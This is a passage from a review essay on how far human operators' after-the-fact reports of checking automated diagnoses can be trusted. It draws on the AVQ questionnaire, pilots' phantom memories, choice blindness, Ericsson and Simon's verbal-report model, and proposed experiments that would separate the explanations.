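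Nartker and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions from one person's wrong answer. The person may have been aware of some other feature, misread the question, pressed the wrong key or forgotten. Because they have only one answer from each participant, they pool thousands of answers and draw conclusions about the group. The AVQ also gives one set of answers per person about a single event, and its evidence for looking without noticing comes from four people.

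None of this weakens the practical conclusion much. When the unexpected shape was on the screen for five seconds, people who denied noticing it could tell its colour and shape only slightly better than chance. In the virtual-reality study, 20 participants did no better than chance on objects they gave the lowest visibility rating. An operator with so little information about the nitrogen flow could hardly use it to overrule the aid. It is fair to say that the operator did not have the reading available when they decided, but not that they were blind to it.

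### People who know and answer otherwise

The classification also assumes that people who knowingly set evidence aside will admit it, but they have reasons not to. The researchers had told everyone always to cross-check, so a participant who says "I saw that the flow was low and confirmed anyway" admits ignoring the point of the exercise. Saying that the flow looked normal is less embarrassing. One such answer would move a person from the discounting category to looking without noticing, which would change the balance a good deal with only five people to classify.

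Misreporting of this kind need not be dishonest. An operator may see a low reading, decide that the meter is broken, and conclude that the real flow is standard. If the operator then answers "standard" when a researcher asks about the flow, the operator is sincerely describing the nitrogen, but the researcher will take the answer as a false report of what the display showed.

The questionnaire can also credit people with more thought than they gave at the time. The one person classified as discounting could report all the contradictory information but gave no clear reason for following the aid. Someone who had weighed the evidence and rejected it might be expected to have a reason. Perhaps he remembered the separate readings and first connected them when the researcher asked how they were related. However, people often struggle to explain decisions they really did make, so the lack of a clear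 reason is weak evidence that he was misclassified.

In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, people who accepted the wrong diagnosis kept to their usual pace. An operator who notices a conflict, thinks about it and decides to trust the aid should take some extra time, whatever they report later. So should one who notices the conflict but forgets it before answering the questionnaire. The steady pace therefore makes both explanations less likely.

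It does not help with the others, because an operator who misreads a low number as standard has no reason to pause, and neither does one who reads the number without connecting it to the diagnosis. The timings also come from different people. The second experiment's logs should contain the times for the five who opened everything, but neither paper reports them. It would be useful to know whether the four who answered wrongly had kept to their usual pace and the fifth had not.

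### The questionnaire since 2012

No published study up to 2026 appears to have used the AVQ again or tried to replicate its result. Other researchers have used the simulator, AutoCAMS, without the questionnaire. In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues had 49 people work in AutoCAMS at 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. and recorded their clicks and repairs. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, the average share of correct repair orders fell from 89% to 17%.

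The morning participants took more diagnostic steps on this fault than they had when the aid was right, but the afternoon participants did not. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. The morning group may have opened extra readings without taking them in, opened unhelpful ones, or not known what the readings meant, since they had trained in the simulator for only 30 to 40 minutes. It is hard to tell from a log which of these happened, and a few questions straight after the decision would have helped.

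### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The simplest improvement would be to vary when the questions come. A researcher could train people as before and have the aid give a wrong diagnosis, then stop the simulation for half of them as soon as the critical reading closes, before they decide. The other half would answer after the decision, as in Berlin. Everyone would choose the nitrogen flow from the same list of values. The explanations predict different answers from people who go on to accept the aid, or would have done so:

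| What happened to the low reading | Answer as the reading closes | Answer after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| It never registered | A guess, usually "standard" | A guess, usually "standard" |
| The person misread it as standard | "Standard" | "Standard" |
| The person took it in, then forgot it | "Low" | "Standard", worked out from the diagnosis |
| The person knew it and set it aside | "Low" | "Low", or "standard" if they don't want to admit it |

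The researcher can't know which of the people stopped before deciding would have followed the aid. With random assignment, though, it is enough to compare the share of wrong answers among everyone who opened the critical reading. If the share is the same before and after the decision, forgetting is not the explanation. If most of the wrong answers appear only after the decision, the AVQ has misclassified forgetful or reluctant people as inattentive.

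To distinguish people who misread the number from people who paid it no attention, the researcher could show the digits in a randomly chosen colour and ask participants to name it. Those who misread the number were still paying attention to it, so they should name the colour correctly more often than chance. The researcher could also ask what the display showed and then, separately, what the participant believed the true flow was, which would identify people who thought the meter was broken. Some participants should see a correct diagnosis with a flow that really is standard. Comparing their answers with the others' would show whether "low" is a more common answer when the flow is low, and so whether people who accepted the aid had taken in anything at all.

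Attribute amnesia needs a different test, because it may already have occurred by the time the reading closes. Following Liu and colleagues, the researcher could warn some participants beforehand that they will have to report the readings. If the warning improves their reports but just as many of them follow the wrong diagnosis, then people were taking in the readings without storing them. If the warning also reduces the number who follow the diagnosis, it has probably made them pay more attention, as we would expect if the problem was inattention.

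The experiment would have to be much larger than the original. In the second Berlin experiment, 4 of 88 people (about 4.5%) opened everything and then misreported it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from that rate to 1%, a researcher would need to question roughly 340 people at each time point, each trained for two days. The conditions of the first experiment would be more practical, since 11 of the 42 people with an aid opened everything and still accepted its wrong diagnosis. If a fifth of participants misreported a reading under those conditions, about 75 people at each time point would be enough to detect a fall to 5%.

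## The case that accounts given afterwards are reconstructions

A recording of the display can show what the nitrogen meter read, but not why the operator accepted the diagnosis. The operator may say that the flow looked normal and the aid had been right all morning. Both things could be true without having influenced the decision. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot observe what influences their judgements and that, when asked, they work out what would plausibly have influenced them and report that.

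Researchers who treat reports of checking as reconstructions draw mainly on this article. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call it perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies, but add that no research programme had continued the work. The article's claims are narrower than its reputation suggests, and they apply much better to some questions about checking than to others.

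### Answers from a shared theory

Psychologists before Nisbett and Wilson had proposed that people are aware of the results of their thinking but not of the thinking itself. George Miller gave the example of asking someone their mother's maiden name. They answer at once, but when asked how they remembered it, they can only say that it came to them. Nisbett and Wilson thought this was far from enough to show that people can't observe how they judge or choose. It also left a puzzle, because people who can't say how they remembered a name readily explain why they like someone, and some of those explanations must be right.

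They proposed that people answer from a theory about what causes what, which they largely share with everyone around them. A man who snapped at a colleague may say that he slept badly, but a stranger who knows that tired people are irritable could have given the same explanation. Even if tiredness was the cause, his correct answer doesn't show that he observed it affecting him.

The theory also predicts that people will report a cause correctly if it is noticeable and sounds plausible, and miss it otherwise. An operator who rejects a diagnosis because of a glaringly low reading should be able to say so. One who accepts a diagnosis out of habit will probably mention the readings too, because people expect such decisions to be based on them.

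Nisbett had encountered the problem in an earlier experiment with Stanley Schachter, in which people received a series of electric shocks of increasing strength. Some first swallowed a dummy pill, which the researchers said would cause palpitations, uneven breathing, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach. Electric shocks usually cause the same symptoms, so the researchers expected people who could blame the pill to find the shocks easier to bear. Those people tolerated four times as much current as people who could blame only the shocks.

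An interviewer then asked each person in the pill group why they had taken more shock than average. One man gave a typical answer, saying that he used to build radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only 3 of the 12 said they had put their symptoms down to the pill. When the interviewer explained the hypothesis, people typically found it interesting and thought it was probably true of many others, but not of themselves.

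Norman Maier's 1931 experiment is more persuasive because Maier knew which hint had helped. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging. The person typically found the pendulum solution within 45 seconds.

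Maier asked people how the idea had come to them. They said that it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Before giving the real hint, Maier also gave some people a useless one by twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help anyone solve the problem. Everyone in this group said the useless hint had helped and denied that the real one had played any part. So even those who had answered correctly may have mentioned the moving cord only because it was the most plausible explanation they could think of. Nisbett and Wilson don't say how many people saw the useless hint, so we can't tell how firm the result is. A long delay can't explain the mistakes, because Maier asked immediately.

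Some of their other evidence is weaker. Researchers who studied attitude change had rarely published what participants said about their own thinking, so Nisbett and Wilson wrote to two leading ones, Elliot Aronson and Philip Zimbardo, to ask. Both replied that participants hadn't described the process the researchers believed had taken place. Zimbardo wrote, "I don't remember any subject who ever described anything like" it. These replies were also retrospective reports, and they came from researchers who had their own theories about what had happened.

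### Reasons, opinions and readings

In one experiment described in the article, George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973) recorded high-school students' opinions on 30 social issues, including busing children to integrate schools racially. A week or two later, they put students who agreed about busing into groups of three and added a fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, who argued the other side. The arguments were very effective, and most of the students who had favoured busing ended up against it.

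The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original opinion, and reminded them that their recall would be checked against their original answers. Students who hadn't been in a discussion recalled their opinions accurately. Students who had been in one and had originally favoured busing remembered, on average, having opposed it. None of the students said that the discussion had changed their mind.

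The busing study is closer to a question about checking than the shock and cord studies are, because the students were reporting a fact about their own past and had a reason to be careful. It suggests that people who have reached a conclusion may remember earlier events as fitting it. An operator who now believes the valve was blocked might remember readings that point to a blocked valve. But an opinion on busing is vaguer than a meter reading, and the students had to think back a week or more rather than a minute.

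Nisbett and Wilson thought that mental processes were hidden from people, but that contents such as feelings were not. They granted that people know facts about their own past and what they are attending to at a given moment, a concession Ericsson and Simon emphasized in their reply. "Which readings did you open?" is a question about facts of this kind, so the theory gives no particular reason to expect a wrong answer. But the theory applies in full to "Why did you trust the diagnosis?", which is about a process.

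### If a stranger would say the same

Nisbett and Wilson proposed a test of whether people know more about their own reasons than they could infer from their theories about what influences people. The researcher describes the situation to outsiders and asks them to guess what would influence a person in it. If participants do know more, their answers should be more accurate than the outsiders' guesses.

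Nisbett and Nancy Bellows (1977) ran this test with women who read a job applicant's file and rated her on qualities such as likeability and intelligence. Several details varied between versions of the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee during her interview. The researchers compared ratings across versions to estimate how much each detail mattered. They then asked participants how much each detail had influenced them, and asked outsiders how much it would influence someone. The two sets of answers agreed closely, but neither corresponded much to the measured effects, except for the ratings of intelligence.

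Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied the following year. According to the summary on PhilArchive, they objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their argument so that no evidence could refute it, had used inappropriate statistical tests and had defined causality incorrectly. The first objection has force because, if a wrong answer shows that people lack access to their reasons and a right answer shows only that their theory happened to be correct, no answer could count in favour of access.

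Agreement with outsiders has the same weakness. A driver who stops at a red light will say they stopped because of the light, and a bystander will say the same. Their agreement doesn't show that the driver is unaware of the real reason. The comparison is informative only when the shared theory is wrong. If participants then make the same mistake as the outsiders, they are probably relying on the theory, although they may have had some inside knowledge and trusted the theory more.

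The statistical objection is equally important. If the spilled coffee makes half the readers like the applicant one point more, out of sympathy, and the other half one point less, the average effect is zero. A comparison of group averages would then count every reader who says the coffee influenced them as wrong, although they are all right. Smith and Miller reanalysed Nisbett and Bellows's data and found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them. They recommended that researchers ask under what conditions people have such access, rather than whether they have it.

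The electric shock study has a related problem. Each person in the pill group took the shocks only once, with the pill. To know that the pill had made a difference, they would have to know how much they would have taken without it, and only the researchers had a comparison group. Nisbett and Wilson could correctly say that the instructions made a difference, whatever the mechanism. But a person can remember everything that went through their mind and still fail to detect a difference between groups.

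These criticisms had some effect. The encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion* describes a tenth-anniversary review of the 1977 paper that questioned its idea of a "process" and argued that introspective access is hard to test unambiguously. In 2002 Wilson admitted that the paper's claims had been too far-reaching. Its central point, that an answer can be fluent, sincere and even correct without being based on memory of the event, has held up better.

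The outsider test works better for checking than it did for job applicants, because a log records what each person opened, so researchers don't have to rely on averages. Suppose an operator opens the nitrogen flow meter at 95 alarms out of 100. A trained outsider who knows this habit but hasn't seen the session can say "yes, they opened it" every time and be right 95 times. An operator who remembers nothing and assumes they did the usual thing will get the same score, so that score isn't evidence of memory. But an operator who correctly says "no" at four of the other five alarms, without wrongly saying "no" at many of the 95, must be using information the outsider doesn't have.

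### Defending somebody else's choice

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues got people to explain a decision they had not made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, they showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then handed the participant a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

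People noticed the switch as it happened on only about 13% of these trials. Including everyone who later said they had suspected something raises the figure to about a quarter. The others explained why they preferred the face in their hand, and some praised a feature, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen lacked, so it can't have been the reason for their choice. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

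In their 2006 article, Johansson and colleagues compared the words people used to explain a real choice with the words people used when tricked into explaining a choice they never made, and found very few differences. One reading is that people make up their reasons in the same way even when nobody has tricked them. But people describing why they like a face tend to say short and rather similar things about eyes and smiles, so a comparison of words might miss a real difference in where those remarks came from.

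The same group has repeated the effect with other kinds of choice. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), 180 supermarket shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and then sampled their choice again. The jars had a compartment at each end, so the experimenters could secretly turn them over. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), 160 people filled in a survey on moral questions, and the researchers used a trick page to reverse the meaning of two statements the participants had already rated. When participants read their answers back, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of the view they had first expressed.

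So people can defend a decision sincerely and in detail without remembering how they made it. These experiments don't show that people can't remember what they did, because in all of them the researcher presents convincing false evidence. The AVQ gives operators no such evidence. The situation would be comparable if the software displayed an incorrect list of the readings an operator had opened and a researcher then asked what they had learned from each.

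### The signs of fire that were not there

The closest evidence from automation comes from airline pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated trips, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point, the system that shows engine data and alerts the crew displayed a false engine fire message, which no other indicator supported. Aviation Today reported that the researchers had reminded the pilots during their preparation that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

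All the pilots shut the engine down. When asked later, 67% reported that at least one other sign of fire had been present. The researchers called this phantom memory. The same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Unlike Maier's participants, these pilots were wrong about what had been in front of them, the kind of fact Nisbett and Wilson thought people could know. They were also professionals dealing with an emergency that their training covers. Phantom memory is therefore the best reason to extend the reconstruction view from people's accounts of why they decided to their accounts of what they saw.

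The figure of 67% needs careful handling, because the pilots had five indicators to be wrong about. If each pilot had the same independent probability *p* of falsely reporting each one, the share reporting at least one would be

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵.

If pilots had a 20% chance of misremembering each of the five indicators, and these errors were independent, about 67% of pilots would misremember at least one. A typical pilot could then have been right about four of the five and still have counted as having a phantom memory. The errors probably weren't independent, since a pilot who remembers a real fire is likely to remember several signs of it. The share of indicators that pilots falsely reported would better measure how unreliable their memories were.

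How the researchers asked also matters. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review describes an interview, while Aviation Today mentions a questionnaire, at least for the question about what would justify a shutdown. A pilot who volunteers that the exhaust temperature was high has produced the false detail unaided, whereas one who ticks "exhaust temperature" on a list may be half guessing. And if the researcher first asks whether a message alone justifies a shutdown, a pilot who says no has implied that their own shutdown was unjustified unless they had other evidence. In either case the questions came after the flight, whereas the AVQ comes at the moment of decision.

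Mosier, Skitka and two other colleagues (2001) found phantom memory again in a study of 48 pilots, this time including two-person crews, so the first result is unlikely to have been a fluke. The study also shows that a second pilot doesn't reliably prevent the error, even though a colleague could point out that the temperature had looked normal. Conversation may even spread the error, because once one pilot has said "fire on the left engine, temperature's up", the other may remember the remark as a reading. It would help to know whether two pilots in the same crew reported the same absent signs, since that would make conversation a likely source.

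The pilots' statement that a message alone is not enough is weak evidence of how they decided, because they had learned it as a rule and could recite it without remembering anything about the flight. Skitka found a similar gap between what students knew and what they did when using an automated monitoring aid. All the students who had the aid correctly recalled that their gauges were always accurate, and on average they thought the aid gave the right instruction about 82% of the time. Yet they followed the aid on an average of 3.92 of the 6 occasions when it told them to do something that the gauges or map contradicted.

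We also could not expect the pilots to name the aid as the cause of their decision. Aviation Today mentions another study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots using traditional paper checklists. The equipment apparently made a large difference, but a pilot who had it cannot know whether they would have kept the engine running with a paper checklist, however well they remember the flight.

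One of the pilots' answers in the 1998 study did correlate with their behaviour. Those who reported feeling more accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, takes this to suggest that accountability encourages more careful analysis. But when the researchers tried to make pilots accountable, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Conscientious pilots may both check more and feel more accountable. Or pilots who remembered checking a lot may have concluded that they must have felt accountable, in which case this answer is also a reconstruction, though one based on an accurate memory of what they did.

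### Seen, inferred or needed

Mosier explains phantom memory as a false sense of coherence. Modern pilots get most of their information from instruments, so they judge a situation largely by whether the displays fit together. A real engine fire should show up in several places, and an experienced pilot knows the whole pattern. Mosier writes that experience can therefore lead pilots to see what they expect "rather than what is there". The same passage also says that pilots justified the shutdown by what they remembered, but seeing something that isn't there is a different failure from remembering it later to defend a decision.

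The first possibility is that the pilots misperceived the displays at the time. This does happen when displays are ambiguous. Mosier describes the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992, in which the pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. Because the aircraft was in a different mode, the setting "–33" gave a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The crew seem to have read the number as what they had intended. A pilot expecting a fire might similarly take a normal temperature for a high one. Misperception is a less plausible explanation when a pilot reports a warning light that wasn't lit or a bell that didn't ring, so its plausibility depends on which absent signs the pilots reported.

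The second possibility is that the pilots perceived the displays correctly, or didn't look, and filled in the signs when someone asked. A pilot who believes there was a fire can infer that the temperature was high, just as an operator can infer the nitrogen flow from the diagnosis. The briefing may have made this easier, because it had recently reminded the pilots of five signs of fire, and they might have confused being reminded of a sign with seeing it.

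Alternatively, the pilots may have remembered the signs because they needed to justify shutting down an engine on evidence they themselves considered insufficient. A remembered temperature reading would have made that evidence seem stronger. They need not have been lying. Goethals and Reckman's students misremembered their opinions even though they knew the researchers would check, which suggests that people can revise their memories without intending to deceive.

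These explanations have different consequences for questionnaires. If pilots misperceive the displays, their reports accurately describe a faulty experience, and researchers learn something about why the pilots made the error. If pilots infer the signs when they recall the event, asking sooner should help. If they are defending themselves, asking sooner may not help unless the questions come before the decision, and who is asking and what depends on the answer may matter more.

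Three changes to the pilots' experiment would help to tell the explanations apart:

| Change | If pilots misperceived the displays | If they inferred the signs when asked | If they were justifying the shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the flight and ask just before the pilot acts | As many phantom signs | Fewer, since memory is fresh | Fewer, since there is nothing to defend yet |
| Ask someone who only watched the flight | As many | As many | Fewer |
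| Say that the alarm was false, then ask | As many | Fewer, since no fire implies no signs | As many or more |

The last change is the most useful because inference and self-defence would have opposite effects on what pilots report. A pilot who has just learned that there was no fire has no reason to infer that the temperature was high, but has more reason to wish it had been. Some pilots might also become more cautious about everything they say, so the researcher should ask about a few signs that were present and see whether reports of those decline too.

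The explanations could all be right for different pilots, or for the same pilot about different signs. If so, a log of what each person checked would be more useful than another comparison of groups. A flight deck can't provide that log for indicators that are always in view, but AutoCAMS can record which readings an operator opens. If an operator reports a confirming value for a reading they never opened, they cannot have misread it. They must have worked it out, guessed it or wanted it to be so.

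## The case that people can report what they attended to

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can accurately report what they consciously attended to, as long as it is still in memory. An operator who reports the value of a meter they opened, for example, may be remembering it. When researchers ask about anything else, such as causes or general habits, people may have to infer an answer.

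Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people know what they are attending to. But Ericsson and Simon thought most of the famous errors in self-reports arose because researchers had asked for information that was never in participants' memory. If Ericsson and Simon are right, researchers who study checking can get trustworthy reports by changing what they ask and when.

### How a reading becomes a report

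Suppose the operator opens the nitrogen flow meter and sees a low number. In Ericsson and Simon's model, the operator first recognises the number. Recognition may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds, and people do not remember its intermediate steps, so they cannot explain how they recognised a 7, for example.

Whatever the operator recognises and attends to enters short-term memory, which holds only a few familiar items at once, perhaps four. These might be "nitrogen flow", "low" and "blocked valve", which the operator can say aloud with no extra thought because they are already in words. To describe the slope of a graph, the operator first has to find words for it, which takes time and may leave the description incomplete.

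The operator then clicks on a tank, and the new reading starts to replace the old one in short-term memory. A demanding side task can clear short-term memory within seconds. Some of what was there survives in long-term memory, but Ericsson and Simon estimate that storing a new combination of familiar items takes eight to ten seconds of processing. Someone who glances at the meter for one second and moves on may remember very little.

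If a researcher asks about the flow a minute later, the operator has to search long-term memory. In the model, a sincere report can then be false in two ways. After twenty similar alarms, the operator may retrieve a reading from the wrong alarm, or they may retrieve nothing and fill the gap with whatever the diagnosis implies.

A report can also be incomplete. An operator who doesn't mention the flow meter may never have attended to the reading, may have forgotten it, or may have it in mind but not report it. So researchers can trust what a report contains more than what it leaves out.

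### Asking what, and asking why

People can usually answer "What did you look at next?" more accurately than "Why did you accept it?" An operator who chose to open the meter probably attended to it, at least briefly, but may never have noticed what caused them to accept a diagnosis. If five correct diagnoses in a row made the operator less careful, they may never have thought "it has been right five times". They would then have no memory of that thought to report, so any answer would be an inference.

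The line between the questions is not perfectly sharp, because an operator may have explicitly thought, "flow's standard, so it's the blocked valve". That thought passed through short-term memory, so the operator can report it as well as they can report the reading, but their report doesn't show that the thought made them accept the diagnosis. The operator can answer "What were you thinking when you confirmed?" by reporting only the thought, whereas "Why did you confirm?" may lead them to theorize about what caused their decision.

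People's answers about where they looked are not always reliable either. Ericsson and Simon say that people often don't attend to where they are looking, because they normally attend to what they see and not to their eye movements. An AutoCAMS operator has to decide to open a reading and can remember that decision, whereas a pilot whose eyes pass over a row of gauges makes no such decision.

Ericsson and Simon also reinterpret Maier's two-cord experiment. Everyone who described solving the problem in more than one step mentioned the hint, a swinging cord, while those who said the solution came in a single step did not. Ericsson and Simon suggest that the hint stayed in short-term memory only for an instant because it triggered the idea so directly. That is plausible, but the pattern is weak evidence for it, because anyone who remembers the hint has an extra step to describe.

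A more serious difficulty is that defenders of the model can explain away almost any error. If a report is wrong, they can say the person never attended to the information, and the wrong report may be the only evidence for that. A fair test needs separate evidence of attention. Attribute amnesia comes close to providing it, since the people who can't name a letter have just used its identity to find it. The model might still hold if people recognise the letter and then keep only its position, but then attending to something would not guarantee that a person can report all its attributes.

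### Thinking aloud

The surest way to record a thought before it is forgotten is to have people say it as it occurs. In a think-aloud study, participants say whatever is going through their minds while they work. The researcher does not ask them to explain their thoughts and, if they fall silent, says only something like "please tell me what you are thinking".

To test whether talking changes people's thinking, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, pooled 94 studies, with almost 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud made almost no difference to how well people did (its correlation with performance was −0.03), but people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than silent people. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

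Ericsson was testing his own theory here, but he and Simon had predicted the effect of explanations in 1980. They cited experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of discs from one peg to another. People who had to give a reason for each move while practising on small stacks later solved a larger one in fewer moves. Asking operators to justify each check as they make it would probably improve their checking, so the researcher would no longer see how they normally check.

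An average near zero can also hide effects in opposite directions. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) had 24 students do four tasks, each under a different reporting condition. Thinking aloud raised accuracy in choosing the better of two gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered accuracy in mental addition by 14. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each score compared came from only six people.

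The addition result fits the model, because people who are holding digits in their heads have little capacity left for talking. The gambles fit the model less well, because they consisted of numbers that anyone can say aloud, so talking should not have affected accuracy. The model did predict a risk for a visual puzzle, but the puzzle showed no significant change. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should include a silent group instead of relying on the theory. This would be easy in AutoCAMS, since researchers could check the log to see whether people who talk open more readings than people who don't.

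Studies of experts may need particular care. Ericsson and Simon describe an unpublished study in which psychologists made clinical judgements, and some explained their reasoning to an experimenter as they did so. Those who explained took two or three times as long as the others, and seem to have changed how they weighted the information.

### How well does talk match behaviour?

Verplanck and Oskamp once seemed to have shown that people don't follow the rules they state. They had people sort illustrated cards into two piles and say which rule they were using. When the experimenters rewarded correct placements, people placed about 72% of the cards correctly but stated a correct rule on only 48% of trials. The gap looks damning until we allow for guessing. If people knew the answer on a share *k* of trials and guessed between the two piles on the rest, then

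*k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.718,

which makes *k* about 44%, close to the share of correct rules.

Dulany and O'Connell (1963), who explained the gap in this way, repeated the experiment. People put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials, though it is easy to follow a rule one has just announced.

Another study in Ericsson and Simon's review is closer to a questionnaire given after a decision. Frankel, Levine and Karpf (1970) asked people what they had based their responses on in problems they had already finished, and the answers accounted for more than 90% of the responses. The problems had simple rules, such as "choose the large letter", and people had little reason to change rules partway through.

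*Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* (2025) describes a more demanding comparison by Williams and Davids, who had soccer players watch simulated play and judge where the final pass would go. The players' spoken reports and eye movements indicated similar areas of the screen. The reports missed some rapid shifts of attention, but they also included information from outside central vision, which the eye tracker did not record. An operator who opens four readings in four seconds would also have trouble reporting every shift of attention, because speech can't keep up.

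### Watching a replay of one's own work

Some people can't think aloud while they work. A pilot who is talking to air traffic control cannot also talk to a researcher, and a heavy workload leaves little attention for speech. In *Uncovering cognitive processes*, Van Gog, Brand-Gruwel and colleagues give such difficulties as a reason to let people work in silence and then show them a recording. The recording shows the screen, often with a marker for where the person was looking. As it plays, the person says what they were thinking while they worked.

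In an earlier study, van Gog, Paas and colleagues (2005), in *Uncovering the problem-solving process*, had 26 people find faults in electrical circuits, a task quite like diagnosing a life-support system. Each person reported in three ways: by thinking aloud, from memory afterwards, and while watching a replay of their gaze, mouse and keyboard actions. With the replay, people said more than they did from memory alone about what they had done, how they had done it and how they had monitored their own thinking, but not about why. They said more about why when thinking aloud than from memory alone, as we would expect if reasons pass through short-term memory during the task and have faded by the end.

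These results are about how much people said, and people can say more without being more accurate. The same caution applies to *Uncovering video-based learning processes* (2026), in which 26 students who had watched educational videos reported most when they saw a replay of their own gaze. Someone watching a replay can also simply describe what it shows, so a comment such as "Now I'm opening the flow meter" may not come from memory.

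Guan, Lee, Cuddihy and Ramey (2006) compared people's comments after a task with a record of their eye movements. Participants did simple and complex tasks with a piece of software, then talked through a recording of the screen. The eye-tracking record showed that they had usually looked at the things they mentioned, and the complexity of the task made no difference.

*Reliability of Self-Reported Awareness Measures Based on Eye Tracking* gives two reasons not to extend this result to direct questions about what people saw. The recording reminds people of what was there, and participants choose what to talk about. They can leave out anything they are unsure of, whereas someone asked "Did you see the warning?" has to answer. Guan and colleagues counted the things people looked at and never mentioned, but these omissions don't show what people would have said if asked.

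The experiment by Russo and colleagues gives some reason to worry that people invent parts of their reports. Some students did additions in silence, then saw each problem again and reported what they had been thinking. They made an average of 13.3 statements per problem, compared with 10.1 from students who talked while adding. They may have been doing the sum again, or the students who talked while adding may have been too busy to mention every step. Students who saw only their answers afterwards made 7.6 statements, which suggests that they could not remember some of the steps without the problem in front of them.

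In a study of how operators check recommendations, the replay could show which readings the operator opened but hide the numbers. The operator could then find their place in the session without seeing the answer on the screen.

### Going back over a critical incident

Accident investigators and field researchers often arrive long after the event and have no recording of it. In 1989, Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor described a structured interview for this situation, called the Critical Decision Method. Klein's group developed it largely by interviewing fire commanders.

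The interviewer asks an experienced person to choose an unusual incident in which their own judgement mattered, and to tell the story from start to finish. Together they put the events on a timeline and mark the points where the person had to make a decision. The interviewer then goes through those points one at a time, asking what the person saw and heard, what they were trying to achieve and which other options they considered. The interview ends with hypothetical questions, such as what a beginner would have done, or what would have changed if some piece of information had been missing.

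The method builds on the critical incident technique, which John Flanagan described in 1954. Flanagan's interviewers asked pilots back from combat to recall a time when they had felt severe disorientation or vertigo, and to describe what they had seen, heard or felt just before it. Ericsson and Simon approved of this technique because interviewees recall one event and the researcher does the theorising. By the same standard, the timeline is the soundest part of a Critical Decision interview. The hypothetical questions may reveal a lot about a commander's expertise, but the commander cannot answer them by recalling the fire.

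It is hard to say how accurate these accounts are, because the incidents come from real work and may be years old, so there is rarely any record of what the person looked at. A researcher can repeat the interview months later to see whether the story has changed, but people can repeat a reconstruction as consistently as a memory. A better test would be to interview control-room operators about a fault during which the system logged their actions, and compare the timeline from the interview with the log item by item.

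Even a good result would apply mainly to memorable events. People choose incidents that surprised them and held their attention rather than routine alarms, and under the model these are the incidents they should remember best.

### Do people know what they go by?

Researchers often ask operators to generalise, for example about which readings they usually rely on, instead of asking about a single event. Ericsson and Simon distrusted such questions. Someone who has to sum up a hundred decisions may generalise from the few they remember, or describe how a sensible person ought to decide.

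Policy capturing is a way to test such summaries. A person judges many cases that differ in several respects, and the researcher works out which weights best reproduce the judgements. In the simplest version, the value of an option is

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where each *x* is the option's score on one attribute and each *w* is how much the person cares about that attribute. Suppose someone who is renting a home gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20. A home that scores 0.8 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.64 to them, and beats one that scores 0.4 and 0.9, which is worth 0.48. The researcher runs the calculation backwards, from choices to weights, and compares the result with the weights that the person states.

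Early studies gave mixed results, and people often claimed to use more of the information than their judgements suggested. Reilly and Doherty used a different test in 1989 and 1992 and got more favourable results. They showed people a set of policies inferred from different people's judgements and asked them to find their own, which they did more often than chance. Some of them apparently knew more about their policies than they could express as numbers. But this doesn't show that they had observed themselves deciding. Someone who knows that they care most about price can find their own policy by picking the one with the largest weight on price, if few other people share that priority.

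Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that the early studies had wrongly assumed that everyone weighs up all the attributes. Many people take shortcuts, such as going by only one attribute. Participants in the new studies made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch, each with nine attributes. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered and which of three shortcuts they had used. The researchers fitted models that allowed for the shortcuts and found that only 40% of people had used the full weighing method.

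They also ran a stricter version of Nisbett and Wilson's outsider test. Each observer saw all of one chooser's decisions and earned more for accurately working out that person's weights and shortcuts.

| | Homes | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Choosers: average correlation between stated and inferred weights | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Observers: average correlation between their estimates and the inferred weights | 0.63 | 0.32 |
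| Choosers who reported all their shortcuts correctly (17% by chance) | 35% | 47% |

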